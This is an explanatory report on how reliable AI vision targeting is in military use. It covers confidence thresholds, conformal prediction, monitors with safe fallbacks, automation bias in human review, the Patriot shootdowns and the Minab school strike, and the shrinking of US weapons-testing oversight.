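| 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 5 | 0.8% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of vehicles the model answers shows how many it must decline to gain each extra nine of reliability. In this invented case, going from one nine (90% correct) to two (99%) means leaving 40% of vehicles to somebody else. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its correctness, the error rate would stay at 10% however many vehicles it declined.

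Abstaining on low-confidence answers stops lowering the error rate once the remaining errors are confident ones. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained vision-language models all gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, apparently without using the relevant part of the image. Neither a confidence threshold nor a vote among the models would have caught these errors. Abstention also doesn't help when the detector misses a tank completely, because there is no answer to withhold.

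To choose a threshold sensibly, a user needs to know what the confidence scores mean. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, nine in ten of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Developers can improve calibration by using a set of labelled images to rescale the scores. This brings the scores closer to the model's actual accuracy but mostly leaves their order unchanged, so the curve barely moves.

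A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may not remain so in a new place, and its general robustness doesn't reliably predict its calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that more robust models tended to be better calibrated in one group of networks trained on a large image collection. It found almost no relationship in similar networks trained on a smaller collection.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

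Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible labels, such as "tank or lorry", with a guarantee about how often the list contains the correct label. It needs labelled images that developers did not use for training.

Suppose developers have 999 such images and want the list to be wrong at most 1% of the time. They give each image a score of one minus the model's confidence in the true label, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as a cut-off, q. For a new image, the software scores each possible label in the same way and lists every label whose score is no higher than q. In general, with n images and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

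If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990, in which case the true label is on the list. This works for any model, but a poor model produces longer lists. To guarantee 99.9%, developers need at least 999 images, because with fewer the list has to contain every possible label.

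The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any of the calibration images would not change the statistics. Images from a new theatre of war break this assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show snow. The lists could contain the right label for every image without snow and 90% of those with it, or 99% overall. In a winter campaign where 60% of images show snow, they would contain the right label only 94% of the time.

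Another problem is that a weapon that acts only when the list has a single label can be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. In 1,000 images, a 99% guarantee allows about ten wrong lists. If 200 of the lists have only one label and all ten errors are among them, 5% of the single labels are wrong. Andéol and colleagues have extended the method from labels to object detection, where a guarantee also has to cover which boxes the software keeps and where it draws them. The images must still be exchangeable.

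### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

New surroundings undermine both calibration and conformal guarantees, so engineers want software that can detect when the surroundings have changed. A network converts each image into a list of numbers. In one common method, the software stores the lists for the training images and raises a warning when a new image's list is far from all of them.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more readable check for rescue drones. Separate software would label the weather and terrain in each scene and compare them with the training images. If a drone saw a possible victim in snow and its training images contained little snow, it would ask a person before it started tracking. The design is reasonable, but the researchers left the full system for future work, so they did not measure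 its benefit.

Both methods should flag a jungle as unfamiliar if the training images show only desert. They are much less likely to flag a tank without its turret, because the rest of the image resembles the training images. Researchers who compare such detectors often test "near" and "far" unfamiliar images separately, and the near ones are generally harder to detect. A good decoy is harder still, because its makers want it to look like something the network was trained to recognise.

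A monitor can catch some types of failure far more often than others. The robot monitor in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) caught 92.3% of failures when a robot set a table but only 47.7% when it sorted waste, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of successful attempts in both tasks. If a robot failed in 100 of 10,000 attempts, the monitor would miss about eight failures at the higher rate, adding 1.1 nines of reliability, and 52 at the lower rate, adding only 0.3. In both cases it would also raise some 300 false alarms, about three for every real failure.

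### Monitors with a safe fallback

A warning helps only if the system can then do something safe. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system in use and switches the system to a fallback when it finds a problem. The fallback should be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, which they can't do with the vision model.

Knight and Leveson describe an early example on the Airbus A310, where two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two programs were enough in both cases because neither system had to identify which program was right.

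The US Air Force and DARPA used the same principle on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew mock dogfights under the control of machine-learned software in 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over at any moment. Ordinary American F-16s have an automatic ground-collision system that takes over if the pilot fails to react, whether from a blackout or any other cause. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Both examples show how engineers can contain a component whose behaviour they can't fully predict, though neither is a test of computer vision.

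Landing by camera suits this arrangement well. In a project that Airbus completed in 2020, a test airliner took off and landed automatically using cameras. A monitor for such an aircraft could compare the position estimated from the cameras with readings from satellite navigation and a radio altimeter. If they disagreed, the aircraft would break off the approach and climb away.

Suppose the camera gives a dangerous position on 1% of approaches, the monitor catches 99% of these errors, and climbing away fails once in 10,000 attempts. About one approach in 10,000 then continues with an undetected error, and failed climbs add only about one in a million. The landing system is therefore about 99.99% reliable, even though the vision system alone is 99% reliable. But the monitor's 99% detection rate must hold for the cases in which the camera fails. If fog impairs both the camera and the monitor,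 the real gain may be much smaller. Climbing away also takes time and height, so it protects an aircraft better at 100 metres than just above the runway.

### When there is nothing safe to do

A fatal accident in March 2018 shows what can happen when an uncertain classification doesn't trigger a fallback. Abraham and colleagues recount that an Uber test car detected a woman six seconds before hitting her. Its label for her changed from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle, which was a sign of trouble. The system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled such braking to avoid erratic driving and had not designed the system to alert the person at the wheel.

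Uber could have let the car brake, but target identification often has no equally safe fallback. If a camera on an air-defence gun can't distinguish an attacking drone from a friendly aircraft, firing may kill a crew and holding fire may let the attacker through. An attack drone that has lost its radio link and can't confirm its target has no harmless way to land, because it carries explosives and will soon run out of power. It can dive into an empty field if there is one, but that loses the weapon and possibly the mission. For a planned strike on a building, holding fire is usually a good fallback, and a commander can wait for more images.

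An independent check is also harder to find. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height without using the camera, but no instrument measures whether a lorry belongs to the enemy. Radar and thermal cameras can confirm that it is a warm metal vehicle of the right size, but so is a farmer's lorry. A person can also review the image, but they see the same picture as the software.

### Using the system only where it works

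Often the easiest way to add a nine to a system's reliability is to stop using it where it fails most. The earlier detector misses 0.1% of vehicles on bare ground and 10% in snow, so if a tenth of encounters are in snow, it misses 1.09% overall. A rule against using it in snow would cut that to 0.1%, a gain of about one nine, without new training images or sensors. Each situation the force rules out also saves about 3,000 trials when testing for 99.9% reliability.

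The rule makes the system less useful, because it rules out a tenth of encounters in an ordinary year and 60% in a winter campaign with that much snow. Limiting Maven's early models to deserts would have prevented them from failing in the Philippines, but it would also have left American forces there without them. Each further restriction also tends to improve reliability less, since no remaining condition is likely to account for as many failures as snow did.

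People or software must also be able to apply a restriction. Soldiers can easily tell whether it is snowing or dark, but not whether the enemy has a new kind of camouflage. The method of Peper and colleagues can estimate whether a safety guarantee still applies in a new environment, but it needs recorded runs from that environment, which an army may not have on the first day of a war.

Some military tasks are already narrow. A long-range drone that attacks a refinery can compare its camera's view with images of that one site, and a defensive system can be restricted to a stretch of sea that civilian ships have left. This restriction removes many of the vessels the system could attack by mistake, although its software is no better at recognising ships. A force that switches its detector off in snow still needs another way to find launchers in those conditions.

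## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

Armed forces often answer doubts about a vision model by pointing out that a person approves what it reports. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). By this argument, a mediocre model may be good enough because the reviewer will catch its errors. Reviewers can do this only if they have information that the model lacked, time to look at it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse approval.

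### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a model reports 1,000 targets and 100 of the reports are wrong, so its precision is 90%. Reviewers check every report. They accept all the correct ones and reject some of the wrong ones:

| Share of errors that reviewers reject | Wrong targets accepted | Precision after review | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 80 | 91.8% | 1.1 |
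| 50% | 50 | 94.7% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Reviewers have to reject nine of every ten of the model's errors to raise reliability by one nine, for example from 99% to 99.9%. If they accept most of the errors, the review barely improves reliability, even though a person has approved every target.

How many of the model's errors reviewers catch depends on their accuracy on the images it got wrong, which is probably lower than their average accuracy. Soldiers who correctly identify 84% of tanks may catch far fewer than 84% of a model's mistakes, because a blurred picture or a wooden replica can mislead both the soldiers and the model.

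Reviewers who see only the model's reports can't recover anything it missed, and they may add misses by rejecting correct reports. If a model finds 99% of launchers and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those detections, about 94% of the launchers remain in the reviewed reports.

### Automation bias and rare errors

People tend to go along with a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the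 most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

If those rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would be right on about 74% of images and the experienced ones on about 78%, both worse than the model alone. Grading a mammogram is subtler than telling a tank from a bus, so military reviewers might do much better on clear images, but they might not when a vehicle fills five pixels.

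*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a much larger experiment on a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers too trusting. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is only a loose guide to how trained analysts behave.

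Rare errors are also hard to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Adding human review to an already good model will probably help less than hoped, because reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of its errors. If a model is right 99% of the time and reviewers overlook 30% of its mistakes, about 0.3% of the accepted reports will be wrong, compared with 1% without review. The 30% comes from volunteers who were looking for tools, not checking labels, so it may not carry over exactly.

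### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented military case of misplaced trust in automated identification involves radar rather than cameras. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

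*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, where there are many more objects the system can confuse, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

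Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage every step of the engagement. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war complacent and did not act on his 1992 warnings about the mode.

By 2003 the Army was training Patriot operators to "trust the system's software", in the Defense Science Board's words. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

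Patriot's error rate looks far worse per engagement than per observation. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two shootdowns might amount to roughly one error per million observations, or 99.9999% reliability. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which means the system's precision was 82% and nearly one launch decision in five was wrong. An operator who watched it correctly ignore friendly aircraft day after day would still have had good reason to trust it.

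The operators could stop a launch but had very little information to help them decide whether to do so. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", as the board put it. Hawley adds that the Army had not properly prepared crews to oversee an automated system. General Michael Vane, who asked for help after the shootdowns, described the crews' problem as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

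After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had reviewed the situation. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

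An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The second look was reasonable, but it depended on one person remembering how a setting changed the meaning of an ordinary order.

Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage, so these errors don't mean that the Army should have switched the automation off. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the balance between human and machine decisions in such a system as difficult to achieve. Forces still get that balance wrong. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's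 *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Maven's users have more control than Patriot's operators do in automatic mode, because a person has to approve a detection before it goes any further. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. GZERO Media reports that he had little idea why the software had flagged them. Kraus argues that Maven's detections let people take a smaller role and so narrow the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting.

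The anecdote is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful reviewer would also have accepted nearly all of the detections if nearly all of them were correct. To know whether the targeter improved reliability, an investigator would have to count the wrong detections the targeter saw and how many of them he rejected.

If a unit made the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders want, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers sharing the work would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to look closely at a picture but not to search other records for a school or a hospital.

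Fast review is sometimes adequate. The people who checked candidate missile sites in south-east China needed only about 1.2 seconds per candidate. They were looking for a fixed and distinctive layout, they expected most candidates to be wrong, and a mistake would not have killed anyone. A targeter who has seen the software be right all morning is looking for less distinctive targets and expects the next detection to be right, and a mistake could kill someone.

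### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). UN and Iranian officials gave a higher toll of at least 168 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

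*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published on the news site Semafor in March, attributed the strike to human error, although many people had at first blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the compound had probably been on a list of targets that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, and had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. On this account, people had classified the site years earlier and the classification was out of date, so the error did not come from a vision model mistaking a school for a military building.

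In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation agreed with the earlier account that the intelligence was outdated, but told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had also relied too heavily on the AI in Maven Smart System. Some had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information about a target, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

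Both accounts can be true, because the software may have worked as designed while its users counted on a check that it did not perform. Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's wrong answer, but here some people seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

The official outcome is still not public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the elections, although people familiar with the investigation said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited an earlier CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. Until the official report is released,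 the findings come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame.

### Could software have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, and the images give his argument some support. Change-detection software lines up two pictures of a place and marks differences that light or season can't explain. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

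Under the usual procedure, though, the comparison would probably not have run. Albergotti's sources said that people review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and refer any anomalies for closer analysis by computer vision. The software therefore checks for changes only after somebody has noticed something odd. A more sensible procedure would be to run the comparison on every target and send the changed ones to people.

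Analysts could feasibly review every flagged target. If the software flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and each review took 20 minutes, the work would take 100 hours, or one working day for about 13 people.

A flag alone might not have been enough, because it would also have had to reach the person who approved the strike. Bloomberg found that one analyst noticed changes at Minab as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many anomalies Maven missed.

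Other people blame the pace. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, but officials said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine.

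Speed explains why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the strike, but not why analysts didn't correct the record in the previous nine years, when they had time. It is also unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. Blaming speed makes most sense if the Pentagon meant the final review to catch old errors, because then the order to move fast removed the last check that could have worked.

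People also make fatal identification errors without AI. Maven was not used in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. A member of the Maven team later argued in a LinkedIn post that the civilians would have lived if the military had deployed such software on drone video sooner. He may be right, but nobody has tested the claim by running the models on the video from that day.

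On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several research institutions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They argued that people who lack information, time or the ability to challenge the software don't really control it. They offered no measurements, but their argument fits the Patriot cases well. At Minab, time and information were clearly short, but the public accounts don't describe anyone who wanted to object and couldn't.

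### Designing a better review

Besides a box and a confidence score, a display could show reviewers the date of the image, older and newer pictures of the same place, and readings from another sensor. At Minab, a reviewer who saw the football pitch next to the label "naval base" would have had an obvious reason to stop.

The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such evidence. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their tasks involved text, but explanations for vision models could easily have the same effect. For example, a coloured patch can mark the part of the image that most influenced the model, but it does not show whether the object is a launcher.

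Another option is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI system more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chose software by its users' preferences might choose badly. Answering first also takes longer, and it can't help when the picture is misleading.

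Supervisors can also insert known errors into the stream of detections. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports laboratory support for a related method. Several attempts to make people miss fewer rare objects failed, but short bursts of practice in which the objects appeared often, with immediate feedback, helped, and the benefit lasted into periods when the objects were rare.

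A unit can also use known errors to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. If it inserts 200 wrong detections and the reviewers reject 150, they catch about 75% of such errors, with a margin of about six percentage points either way. The unit could then use that figure in the calculation at the start of this section instead of assuming that people catch everything. However, the inserted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because an obvious error, such as a bus labelled as a tank on a sunny day, tests reviewers very little.

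In a targeting system, this method also carries a risk that airports don't face. If a reviewer accepts a fake target and the software fails to remove it, somebody may attack it. Inserting the errors into recorded video during training would be safer, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise may pay closer attention than usual.

Limiting the pace of decisions gives reviewers time to use the evidence, but it requires more people or fewer targets. If each detection took five minutes to review, a thousand an hour would require about 83 reviewers. A commander could avoid much of that work by sending only some detections for slow review, such as those of buildings near homes or those with records more than a year old. The evidence for a limit comes mainly from cases like Minab rather than from trials that varied the pace and counted the errors. In air defence, a limit may be impossible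 because reviewers must decide before the missile arrives.

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory's investigators made two recommendations for systems that must act that fast, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* summarises as redesigning the automation to give operators effective control and re-examining how much expertise crews need. Hawley mainly complained that the automatic mode offered few points at which a person could influence an engagement, so crews had to accept nearly all of it or stop it altogether. An operator might instead let the system engage ballistic missiles automatically but require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. That would not have saved the F-18, because the system had already classified it as a ballistic missile. Crews would therefore also need an independent source, such as a working radio identification system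 or another radar, to recognise when the classification is wrong.

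## What do defence organisations require, and what do they carry out?

After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators recommended redesigning the automation and rethinking how much expertise crews need. Such recommendations change little until someone requires them, funds them and checks the result. Defence ministries have written many requirements for AI. The main ones prescribe a process or call for an argument, and none limits the share of targets a vision model may miss. In the United States, the offices that check compliance have shrunk while the use of AI has grown.

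### What the rules require

The main American rule for weapons that can choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets guidelines meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle. Because "minimise" doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, two officials could reasonably disagree about whether one wrong target in 100 is few enough. The other requirements concern process. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions and test it again after changing its software, and people must be able to intervene if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service.

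Weapons whose operator selects the target do not need senior approval, although the testing requirements still apply. Most camera-guided attack drones work this way, so senior officials may never review a drone that tends to lock onto the wrong vehicle. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through it.

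In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text annually. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This is close to the engineering definition but again gives no figure. The order also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon that a rapid update could put American troops and their allies at risk, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the revision compressed testing. The 90 days ran out in early September, and it isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Congress's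 defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses.

The Pentagon's more detailed instructions are in Manual 5000.101, which its operational test office published in December 2024. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use a system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers who don't work for the developer judge how well it does. The manual sets procedures for planning such tests of AI-enabled systems. It doesn't set a pass mark, so the required reliability has to come from each programme. It may also change soon, because the office promised in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals. (DOT&E is short for the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.)

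British policy relies more on judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly covers object-detection software for surveillance, but deliberately provides no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it. Risk owners, the officials who answer for particular risks, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence. This is sensible, since a single number would be too strict for a detector that only helps an analyst and too lax for one that steers a missile. But it leaves risk owners with no fixed figure to cite when they want to resist pressure to field a system quickly.

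JSP 936 deals directly with distribution shift. A team that buys a civilian robot or drone must identify how military conditions differ from those its makers designed it for, and test how far performance drops. A team may adapt a requirement it can't meet, provided it assesses and manages the added risk.

The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI describes the main kinds of attack on a model and recommends good practice, but its recommendations are not binding.

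Civil aviation sets numerical limits on failure rates, but they apply to the aircraft's systems as a whole, and the strictest are too low to demonstrate by testing software. Regulators therefore require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would do more harm. As part of that process, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions under which the network will work, show that their data cover those conditions, keep separate data for testing, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new images.

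| Document | Failure rate | What it mainly sets |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | None | A process of testing, retesting and, for some weapons, senior approval |
| US Manual 5000.101 | None | A process for operational tests |
| UK JSP 936 | None | An argument that the evidence justifies the reliance |
| European Defence Agency white paper | None | Advice |
| Civil aviation rules | For aircraft systems | A number for the system and a process for its software |

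### One claim and its evidence

Engineers can set out the kind of argument that JSP 936 calls for in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose an army wants to put a detector on its reconnaissance drones. The main claim might be that version 7 of the detector misses no more than 1% of armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, without snow and from up to 300 metres away. That claim depends on several others:

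| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1% is acceptable | A second drone searches the same ground before troops cross it | The second drone carries the same detector |
| The detector misses no more than 1% | Two misses in a planned test of 628 encounters | The vehicles all appeared on one clear afternoon |
| The test resembles real use | Records of terrain, light and distance from the test and from recent missions | The enemy has welded cages onto its turrets |
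| Testers knew the right answers | They parked the vehicles themselves | They forgot to log some vehicles |
| The tested version is the one in use | Testers ran the compressed model on the drone's own computer | The supplier changed the model last week |
| Crews will stay within the limits | The software won't start a search at night, and crews learn not to use it in snow | Crews have no other way to search in snow |

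The argument depends on every row. If the supplier changed the model after the test, the army can learn little from the 628 encounters about the detector it now has.

The third column is the most useful, and people who did not build the system should fill it in. Suppose a reviewer notices that none of the test vehicles had a turret cage, although a third of the enemy's tanks do. The army can exclude caged tanks from the claim, which makes the detector much less useful, or pay for a few hundred more encounters with caged tanks. It can also accept the gap and record who accepted it.

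A good case also states in advance what would make the army withdraw the detector. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of six or more misses in 200 checked encounters would be only about 1.6%. If units report six, the army should stop relying on the claim until it knows why.

An assurance case can also miss a serious danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People could easily make the same assumption about a detector with a good record in the desert.

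### The test office after the cuts

Independent checks are supposed to catch a weak case. In the United States this is largely the job of DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times (2026). Many of those posts were already empty. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* put the staff before the order at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel.

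The office has since recovered slightly. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, lists 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The cyber team was almost back to its old size, with nine posts instead of ten, but the land warfare team had five instead of 19. Hegseth's reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose remit was probably the closest to AI.

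The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The drop is only partly a loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, there are now 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

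DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, subjects they didn't know well, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times points out that the audit identified this risk but did not confirm a case of it. That caution is fair, but such a case would be hard to find because the office that would have documented it has lost staff.

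The gap may matter most for AI because the Pentagon often acquires new technology by a faster route. Its "middle tier of acquisition" lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Action officers worried that the services could use the faster route to avoid legally required tests.

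The public now sees less of the office's work too. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon's reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. The concern has some merit, but anyone who wanted the older reports had years to copy them. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that a 2011 law plainly requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

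Congress has responded mainly with audits, letters and deadlines. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Pentagon to explain the missing reports by 26 August, Military Times reported. A letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026) described the staff cuts as "costly and reckless" and stated that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them. Congress had also directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider explicitly requiring oversight of middle-tier programmes, since DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover them.

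The Responsible AI Division is meant to help the Pentagon put its AI principles into practice. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which summarised press reports of a GAO audit published that October. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. A council that brings parts of the Pentagon together on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during the current restructuring. Meanwhile, the use of Maven Smart System was growing quickly.

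The Pentagon is also preparing to rely more on software. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas at present a person initiates each action. If such systems are used, people will catch fewer of the model's errors before they take effect, so testing will matter more.

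### The argument for speed

Hegseth justified the cuts by claiming that testing had become a burden. His order described some of DOT&E's work as redundant and nonessential, and he concluded that the office slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

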